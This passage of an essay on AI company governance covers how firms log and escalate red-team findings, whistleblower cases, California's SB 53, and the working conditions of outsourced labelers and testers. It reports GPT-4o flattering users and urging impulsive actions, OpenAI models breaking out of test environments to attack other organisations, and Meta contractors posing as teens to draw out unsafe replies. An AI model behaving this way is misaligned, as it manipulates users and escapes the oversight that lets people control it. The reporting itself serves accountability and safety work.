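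Before testing starts, the company should name one person who will decide what to do about serious findings. Otherwise, everyone at a launch meeting may hear about a serious finding and assume that someone else is dealing with it. The decision-maker needs the authority to delay the launch, and preferably their bonus should not depend on the launch date.

A decision-maker who overrules a finding should write down why, and the engineer should be able to add her reply. The record might read:

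> The model writes racist abuse if the user claims to be a novelist. We will launch on Thursday anyway. A new filter stops 46 of the 50 prompts we tried, and we expect to fix the rest within two weeks. If users report more than 20 cases in the first week, we will switch off fiction writing. The tester thinks we should wait, because the other four prompts are easy to guess. D. Ruiz made this decision on Tuesday.

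The company's reason for accepting the abuse has to address the finding, and "We need to launch on Thursday" only explains why the company is in a hurry.

The engineer also needs a way to raise findings without going through her manager. If a serious finding gets no answer within two working days, the log could automatically send it to someone more senior, so she doesn't have to go over her manager's head herself. If her manager tells her not to log something, or if the decision-maker is the problem, she should be able to go to someone outside her reporting line who has access to the board.

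Company lawyers may dislike keeping a log of overruled warnings, because people who sue a company can often obtain its internal records, and the log would look bad in court. But emails and chat messages already record such warnings, usually without the reasons for overruling them. The company is probably better off if its records also show why it went ahead.

The log also helps the company learn how much weight to give hunches. Suppose testers felt uneasy about 10 of the last 40 updates, and the company later had to withdraw 4 of those 10 but only 1 of the other 30. The updates that made testers uneasy were 12 times as likely to be withdrawn, so the company should take the next hunch seriously. If it had withdrawn none of the 10, it could worry less about the next one.

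### When the launch went ahead anyway

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing to update GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that automated tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI has since said that launching was "the wrong call".

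The testers' unease deserved more weight because the user trial couldn't easily count flattery against the model. The trial measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. According to a New York Times story reprinted in the Khaleej Times, users in the trial were more likely to come back to this version daily, and the product team had come to treat return visits as an important measure.

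Accounts differ on what the testers reported. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the official test results. A log where testers could record hunches would help prevent that. OpenAI later promised to block launches based on such judgments, even when user trials look good. Neither account mentions any tester suffering for speaking up, so colleagues could have concluded that it was pointless rather than risky.

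Google had faced a similar choice with Bard two years earlier. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that some employees asked to test the chatbot had called it a liar, and one had pleaded with Google not to launch it. Bloomberg also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance team, had overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. Overruling testers isn't wrong in itself, and a limited launch can be a reasonable response to their doubts, but the company needs to tell them what it did about the risks they listed.

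Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, had trouble finding anyone who would take responsibility for deciding what to do about a problem he reported. In late 2023 he was testing the company's image generator in his own time and found that it could produce violent and sexualized pictures. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, which had supplied the underlying model. He published an open letter, then took it down after Microsoft's legal department told him to. CNBC reported that in March 2024 he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had internal channels for them. It had earlier said that the techniques he reported did not get past its safety filters. A company that builds a product on someone else's model should still name one of its own staff to decide what to do about a finding, who can also pass it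 to the supplier and tell the employee what came of it.

In 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures, according to a longer version that Business Standard reprinted under the same title. Some months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked other organizations. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns, but needs to improve faster, according to 杨's Chinese summary of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026).

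The employees did get an answer, although the headline says OpenAI ignored them. The answer was about the release date and didn't address their warning about monitoring. An executive who had to write down why the monitoring was good enough would at least have had to look into it, though nobody can say whether that would have prevented the attacks.

These four cases became public because something went wrong or someone was unhappy. When an engineer reports a weakness and her manager promptly fixes it, the press doesn't hear about it, so the cases can't show how often companies ignore warnings. An Anthropic spokesperson did tell Mills that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security, but didn't say whether a staff warning had prompted the delay.

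### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR while it investigated that summer's attacks. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation and on commitments between companies to keep their models monitorable. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it did not disclose the specific reasons. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees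 question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They say they acted within the company's norms at the time. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them and kept his managers informed. Wang had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, that IT hadn't removed it when she asked, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

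Korbak and colleagues also argue that the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to speak. If conduct that was normal last month can now get people fired, they write, everyone has to guess what is allowed. This could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds to fire all three. An engineer who doesn't know what the three did can't tell whether she is doing the same thing, so it is safest for her to talk less to outside evaluators. But the claim comes from people who had just lost their jobs and were no longer inside the company. An anonymous staff survey, ideally run by an outside party, could test it.

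The dismissals don't establish a motive either. Safety staff raise concerns as part of their work, so many of those who lose their jobs for unrelated reasons will have raised one recently. If 60 percent of a safety team raises a serious concern in a given year, and concerns don't affect who gets fired, about 60 percent of those fired will have raised one. Three people picked at random from that team would all have done so about 22 percent of the time. Comparisons with similar cases would be better evidence, such as whether other employees who broke the same rule kept their jobs. Only the company, or someone with access to its records, can make those comparisons.

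An employer may have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing why it fired someone, but it can tell the person in writing. It can also tell the remaining staff which rule was involved and give examples of what they may and may not share. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Before firing anyone who has recently logged a serious finding, a company should have someone outside that person's reporting line review the grounds, including how the company treated earlier violations. The review will sometimes delay a justified dismissal, but the company can suspend the person's access to sensitive files in the meantime.

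### Why some fears reach the press

In November 2026, more than two dozen sources described internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI to Mills. Researchers and other employees said they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

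The story doesn't show how common these fears are, since two dozen people are a small share of the two companies' staff and a reporter's contacts are not a random sample. It also doesn't show that the sources had kept quiet at work, since they were describing a debate inside the companies. According to NPR, more than a thousand staff members at leading AI companies signed a public letter in July 2026 calling for a slowdown. Korbak and colleagues put the number of signers from OpenAI at 394.

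Someone might still go to a reporter for several reasons. Official channels usually deal with specific findings. An engineer can easily log a prompt that produces abuse, but would find it harder to log a belief that the chief executive cares too much about revenue, especially if the chief executive's staff run the channel. Anthropic's capability survey, for example, gave staff no obvious place to write that the company should stop training new models. A news story also puts more pressure on executives than an internal report does, and an employee who thinks earlier warnings changed nothing may feel that going to the press is the only option left.

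Companies can give staff another way to voice such opinions. A board could meet a group of randomly chosen technical staff twice a year, without executives, and ask whether they trust the company's launch decisions. An outside party could collect written answers from those who don't want to speak in front of colleagues. Some people will still prefer the press. But the board would hear the reasons for a worry and could ask follow-up questions, which it can't do with an anonymous quotation in a newspaper.

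### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken a law, but much of what worries AI company staff breaks no law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage.

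California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap. It bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. According to FindLaw's copy of the text, the law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

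Most findings from ordinary testing fall well short of a catastrophic risk. According to the definitions on FindLaw, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

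| What a staff evaluator reports | Protection under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| The model writes racist abuse for anyone who claims to be a novelist | None, unless the company has also broken a law |
| The model flatters users and feeds their delusions | Probably none, because any deaths would come from separate incidents and not in one of the listed ways |
| The model gives expert help with a nerve agent that isn't available elsewhere | Likely, if she is a covered employee and has reasonable cause to see a specific and substantial danger |
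| The company publicly denies a catastrophic risk that its own tests found | Likely for any employee of a large developer, because materially false statements about such risks break the law |

These are interpretations of the statute, and a court could decide a borderline case differently. It is also unclear whom the law covers. It protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls this definition quite narrow. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research group LawAI, says it probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety. A specialist who tests models for weapons knowledge would have a good case for being covered, while an engineer who red-teams for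 one Friday might not. Vendor workers have no protection unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees.

The law applies only to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known examples. Employees of other California companies are still covered by the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected violations to a government agency or a manager.

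Developers that meet this threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports of catastrophic risks or violations of SB 53. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This is a good model for letting staff bypass a manager, and a company could use the same channel for ordinary findings. But the law lets employees use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, and protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause". As LawAI points out, someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired her.

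Retaliation is hard to prove, but SB 53 makes it somewhat easier. A fired employee has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge considering a temporary order, such as one giving her back her job during the case, must take into account the chilling effect on other employees. State fines for retaliation reach only $10,000 per violation, so the employee's own lawsuit is a greater threat to a large company.

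Protection elsewhere varies. New York covers contractors as well as employees, and reports of a serious danger to even one person can qualify, according to LawAI. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would let employees take warnings about AI to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and would give those who suffer retaliation their job back with double back pay. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the OpenAI dismissals, twenty House Democrats asked the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

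These laws may not be much help to the engineer who found the racist abuse, so the company has to protect her. It could promise in her contract not to penalize her for any finding she logs in good faith, even a minor or mistaken one, and let an outside arbitrator settle disputes. It could make the same promise to vendor workers, whom SB 53 doesn't cover.

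## Choosing between staff, contractors and outside testers

A company that doesn't want its own staff to read torture scenes can pay outside workers to do it. An outsourcing firm can supply a team quickly, and managers at the AI company don't have to deal with reluctant engineers. But the scenes are just as disturbing for the outside workers, who may earn less, have worse health care and find it harder to refuse. Before comparing prices, a planner should ask whom the work could harm, what those people get for taking the risk, and whether they can turn it down.

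### Four working arrangements

Besides salaried staff and vendor workers, a company can use gig raters or independent testers. Gig raters are usually self-employed and take paid tasks on an online platform. Independent testers include researchers at universities and nonprofits. The table shows typical arrangements, but contracts and national laws vary widely.

| | Salaried staff | Vendor workers | Gig raters | Independent testers |
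|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | High, often partly in shares | Much lower, rarely with shares | By the task or hour | From their own employer or a grant, sometimes nothing |
| Health cover | Usually good | Depends on vendor and country | Usually none through the work | Through their own employer, if any |
| Job security | Moderate | Often ends with the client's contract | Almost none | Doesn't depend on the AI company |
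| Power to decline | Limited by reviews and promotion | Limited by the vendor and its client | Can skip a task, but loses the pay | Strong |
| Access to the model | Deep, including unreleased models | Whatever the client provides | Usually a chat window | The public product, or more by agreement |
| Freedom to publish | Very little | Very little | Little | Greatest, unless they accept limits in return for access |

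Gig raters can skip a task without explaining themselves, but a rater who needs the money that week is less free to refuse than a salaried engineer who can switch to tax questions for the same pay.

Independent testers can also depend on the company. OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to help test GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Gillespie and colleagues observe that companies often reward such experts with prestige, free use of the model or job opportunities rather than money. An expert who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to soften criticism of its model.

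### The Kenyan workers who labeled abuse for OpenAI

In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. OpenAI wanted labeled examples of abuse to train a filter for its models. Around three dozen workers worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Some of the passages described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail.

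*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. Sama said that its rate also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors, and that workers could earn from $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax. The company wouldn't say which jobs paid the most.

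Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which leaves two to four minutes for each. Sama said the number was 70, or almost eight minutes each. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long.

All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They were entitled to counseling but said the sessions were unhelpful, and that pressure to be productive made them rare. One said managers repeatedly turned down requests for individual sessions. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups.

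OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It also said it had understood that workers could opt out of any task without penalty and that their exposure to explicit content would be limited.

The pay structure makes it doubtful that anyone could opt out without penalty. Junior labelers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. The bonus stopped when the project ended. If it also stopped when someone moved to milder work, opting out would have cost them 29 percent of this combined pay. A client that wants workers to be free to refuse has to specify in the contract what happens to their bonus if they do.

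The project ended early after a dispute over images. In February 2022, Sama delivered 1,400 sexual and violent images to OpenAI for $787.50. According to a billing document, some were in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication, and that it had never intended to collect such images and had not opened them. Sama said OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the work began, and that Sama's East Africa team had immediately raised concerns. Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI. Workers said managers had told them the reason was a critical TIME story about Sama's work for Facebook.

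By Sama's account, people outside OpenAI successfully refused a request. But the firm made the decision, and much of the harm fell on the labelers. Most moved to other projects without the bonus, and some lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when the company told them it wanted to spare them such content, they answered that "it was a way to provide for our families".

Protecting their income would have cost about $20,000, enough to pay 36 people the $70 monthly bonus for the eight months left on the contracts. That is less than half of the roughly $50,000 left unspent, since the contracts were originally worth about $200,000 and OpenAI put their final value at about $150,000.

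### The contractors who posed as teenagers for Meta

In June 2026, WIRED revealed that hundreds of contractors had posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI for Meta. The Dublin firm Covalen ran the project, known internally as Cannes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* that one round in August 2025 involved more than 45,000 prompts, and that the work was still going on in April 2026.

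The contractors created accounts with false ages under 18, sent prompts and pictures, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. 凤凰网科技's *Meta内部项目曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation, reports that the project instructions described the prompts as usually meant to draw out answers that a chatbot's safety system should refuse. One spreadsheet held 3,748 prompts, including hundreds about suicide and self-harm, hundreds about eating disorders, and at least 239 about sex or romance. Many were written as if by a child in crisis. eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* reports that some of the pictures showed pills, knives and nooses.

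If 300 people had split the August round equally, each would have sent about 150 prompts, no more than Sama's labelers say they read in a single shift. But the number of items is a poor guide to the strain, because a contractor who writes as a suicidal child and waits for the answer may find even a few dozen prompts hard. In 爱范儿's *ChatGPT这些翻车回答，居然是Meta找外包干的* (2026), an anonymous worker recalls many things they would rather not have seen. The worker says everyone they knew on the project was shocked by some of the prompts and expected to get into trouble.

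Meta called the testing responsible and standard in the industry, and said it did not train its own models on the results. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* adds that the documents WIRED saw don't show what Meta did with the data. None of the three companies whose chatbots Meta tested knew about the tests. Character.AI said the tests broke its terms of service, OpenAI was looking into the matter, and Google couldn't tell whether the tests broke its terms.

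Learning how chatbots answer children in crisis is a legitimate aim, but Meta's reply defended the testing and didn't address what it was like for the testers. The testers also had reason to worry about using false identities on another company's service. A salaried engineer could ask the legal department about that, while a contractor would probably have to go through the vendor. A company that orders such tests should tell the testers in writing that it takes legal responsibility for the tests.

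Common Sense Media, an independent group, did similar work on Meta's chatbot and published the results. *Meta AI* warns parents that the chatbot regularly missed signs of self-harm and helped teenage users plan dangerous activities. By contrast, the public learned about the Cannes tests only because people leaked them.

### When the client ends the contract

In April 2026, Covalen told its staff that 720 jobs were at risk, more than 500 of them in AI annotation, according to The Journal, an Irish news site. Some of its workers do much the same work as staff red-teamers, writing prompts meant to get around the safety measures in Meta's AI products. Shopifreaks' *Meta contractors at Dublin AI labeling firm Covalen protest layoffs* (2026) reports that people with less than two years' service would get no severance, and the rest would get the legal minimum of two weeks' pay per year worked. A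 Meta rule also barred those laid off from joining another Meta vendor for six months.

Meta said it was reducing its reliance on vendors as it introduced more advanced AI systems. At a protest covered in RTÉ's *Covalen workers protest at Meta's HQ in Dublin*, a union organizer said outsourced workers could not go on being "the shock absorbers for the AI transition". Covalen pointed to its employee assistance program. Workers usually lose access to such programs when their job ends or soon afterwards.

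Other vendors have made similar cuts. Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after losing a Meta contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In Barcelona, the Canadian firm Telus laid off 2,062 people in 2025, citing the end of its moderation contract with Meta. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a minority union has sued Telus and Meta, calling the layoffs retaliation. More than half of the laid-off workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin. They would have lost their jobs when the whole operation closed, whatever the reason for closing it, so the overlap doesn't prove retaliation. The court would need evidence of why the contract ended.

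Salaried staff can lose their jobs too, as Meta's 8,000 layoffs in 2026 showed. CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* reports employees' claim that Meta used AI to choose whom to lay off and disproportionately picked people on medical, parental or family leave. If the claim is true, a staff evaluator who takes medical leave after a disturbing project may be risking her job.

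### What moderators have won in court

Facebook moderators in the United States, many of whom worked for vendors, sued the company in 2018 over psychological harm. In *Scola v. Facebook*, the company agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million without admitting wrongdoing, and a California court later approved the settlement. It covered more than 10,000 current and former moderators, an average of less than $5,200 each before legal fees. Each moderator could receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more. Because the case settled, the court never decided whether Facebook was liable for the health of people it didn't employ.

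That question is still open in Kenya, where the first former moderator sued in 2022. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but the Court of Appeal ruled in 2024 that the cases could go ahead. One group of 185 former moderators is suing Meta and Sama, among others. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, had assessed 144 of them. He diagnosed all 144 with PTSD, generalized anxiety disorder or major depression, and found severe or extremely severe PTSD symptoms in 81 percent.

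A psychiatrist's assessment is better evidence of illness than a questionnaire. But the moderators had volunteered for it as part of a lawsuit, and there was no comparison group, so the 81 percent can't serve as an estimate for moderators in general. Even if none of the other 41 had severe symptoms, the rate for the whole group would still be about 63 percent. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a Sama moderator, a former university science teacher, who within weeks of starting recognized people he knew in the material.

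More claims followed in 2026. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports a suit for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million (roughly $900,000) per person. One worker, identified only by a code name, accuses Meta and Sama's Kenyan company of intimidation and of dismissing people who didn't conform. In November, Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reported that The Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, had called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

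An AI company can't yet rely on outsourcing to protect it from such claims. The courts are also an unreliable remedy for the workers, some of whom have waited more than four years.

### Choosing people because they are easy to reach

The Belmont Report's principle of justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. The report notes that poor patients on hospital wards once bore much of the burden, while the improved care went mainly to private patients. It calls for ethics boards to check whether researchers are choosing people for their "easy availability, their compromised position, or their manipulability" rather than for reasons related to the research.

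Vendor workers and staff evaluators are mostly not research participants, but a company can still ask why the work goes to these people in particular. OpenAI needed labelers who read English well, and it could have found them in many countries, including its own. Low wages are a likely reason the work went to Nairobi. The labelers got a wage but no stake in OpenAI, which was discussing a $29 billion valuation by the time their story came out.

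The workers' protest supports the objection that they wanted the work, and that taking it away in the name of justice made them poorer. A company can instead keep offering the work and improve the terms, for example by raising the basic salary so that nobody depends on a bonus for reading abuse.

The principle applies inside the company too. Junior employees are easy to reach, their time costs less, and they may hesitate to say no in their first year. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI companies ask them more often, but a company can check its own records. Suppose 8 of 40 employees are junior and they worked 20 of the last 40 graphic sessions. The junior employees averaged 2.5 sessions each and the others about 0.6, a fourfold difference that individual managers may not have noticed.

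### Asking people who are targets of the abuse

A Jewish engineer may recognize an antisemitic code word that her colleagues miss, so a manager has good reason to want her help. Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear whether companies rely unfairly on employees from minorities to make up for a lack of diversity. They also warn that asking marginalized people to explain their own marginalization can become exploitative.

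Her knowledge is a reason to ask for her judgment, but not to give her most of the testing hours. She could spend an hour listing code words and correcting the rating guide. Colleagues could then write the prompts, read 200 answers, and bring her only the 20 they can't agree on. The Chinese red team that gradually moved its pornography tests from men to women had a much weaker reason, since the men just disliked the work.

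Someone other than the employee's manager should ask her to do the testing, and should accept a no without wondering aloud who else could do it. If she agrees, the company should count the time as expert work in her performance review and reduce her usual work that week. If the task is well outside her job, the company could pay her what it would pay an outside consultant. She should also have a say in how the company fixes the problem, because many people would find it insulting to explain why a joke is antisemitic and then see the company release a model that still tells it.

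Assigning the work by identity also carries a legal risk in the United States. Federal law bars employers from discriminating by race, religion or sex in the conditions of a job. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a transfer as discriminatory has to show some harm, but not significant harm. The case concerned a police officer's transfer, and a court might treat a red-teaming assignment differently. But if a manager gives an employee antisemitic prompts because she is Jewish, that reason is part of what she would need to prove discrimination.

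### Whether employees should take the worst work

There is a good argument for keeping the most distressing work inside the company. Employees often own shares, so they gain if the model succeeds, and they usually have better health care than vendor workers. They are also harder to ignore, because an executive who meets a distressed red-teamer in the cafeteria has a stronger reason to reduce the exposure than one who only sees a monthly invoice from a vendor in Nairobi.

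The cases support this only in part. Meta's employees won at least a pause in keystroke logging by protesting, while Covalen's workers were marching for more than the legal minimum in severance. But xAI's tutors were employees too, and that didn't make it easy for them to decline to share their faces and voices. The gains are also uneven, since an early engineer may own millions of dollars in shares while an office assistant who helps with the same test may own almost none.

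The opposing argument, that outsiders are freer to say what they find, is largely wrong about vendor workers. The four Sama employees spoke to Perrigo anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods, and the Cannes worker who described being shocked was also anonymous. People whose income doesn't come from the company or its vendors can publish under their own names much more easily. Common Sense Media could tell parents that Meta's chatbot was failing teenagers, and METR could publish its objections to Anthropic's survey, though METR's later study of Anthropic had to leave out a good deal.

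A company can act on both arguments by having different people do the graphic work and publicly check it. It should first cut the total amount of graphic work. It can then directly hire people who know what the remaining work involves and choose to do it, and give them the same benefits as other staff, so that it doesn't have to make engineers do it. Independent testers can examine the methods and a sample of the results, and publish their assessment, without reading thousands of the worst outputs. People outside the company will still have to do some of the rating, since staff don't represent users.

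Direct employment costs more, and a company might respond by testing less. For smaller companies in particular, a vendor may be the only affordable option. Its contract can then cover at least these points:

- Workers who decline graphic material get other work at the same pay, including any bonus.
- The client sets a daily limit on exposure, and the vendor can't set quotas that undermine it.
- The client pays for therapy through an outside provider, for a year after the work ends.
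- If the client leaves early, workers get several months' notice or the equivalent pay, and can join another vendor at once.
- Workers may talk about their conditions and symptoms, and can report problems to the client without going through the vendor.

The client also has to check that the vendor keeps to the contract. OpenAI believed that Sama's workers had individual counseling and could opt out freely, but the workers Perrigo interviewed said counseling was hard to get. A short anonymous survey of the three dozen labelers, sent without involving their managers, could have revealed the problem within weeks.
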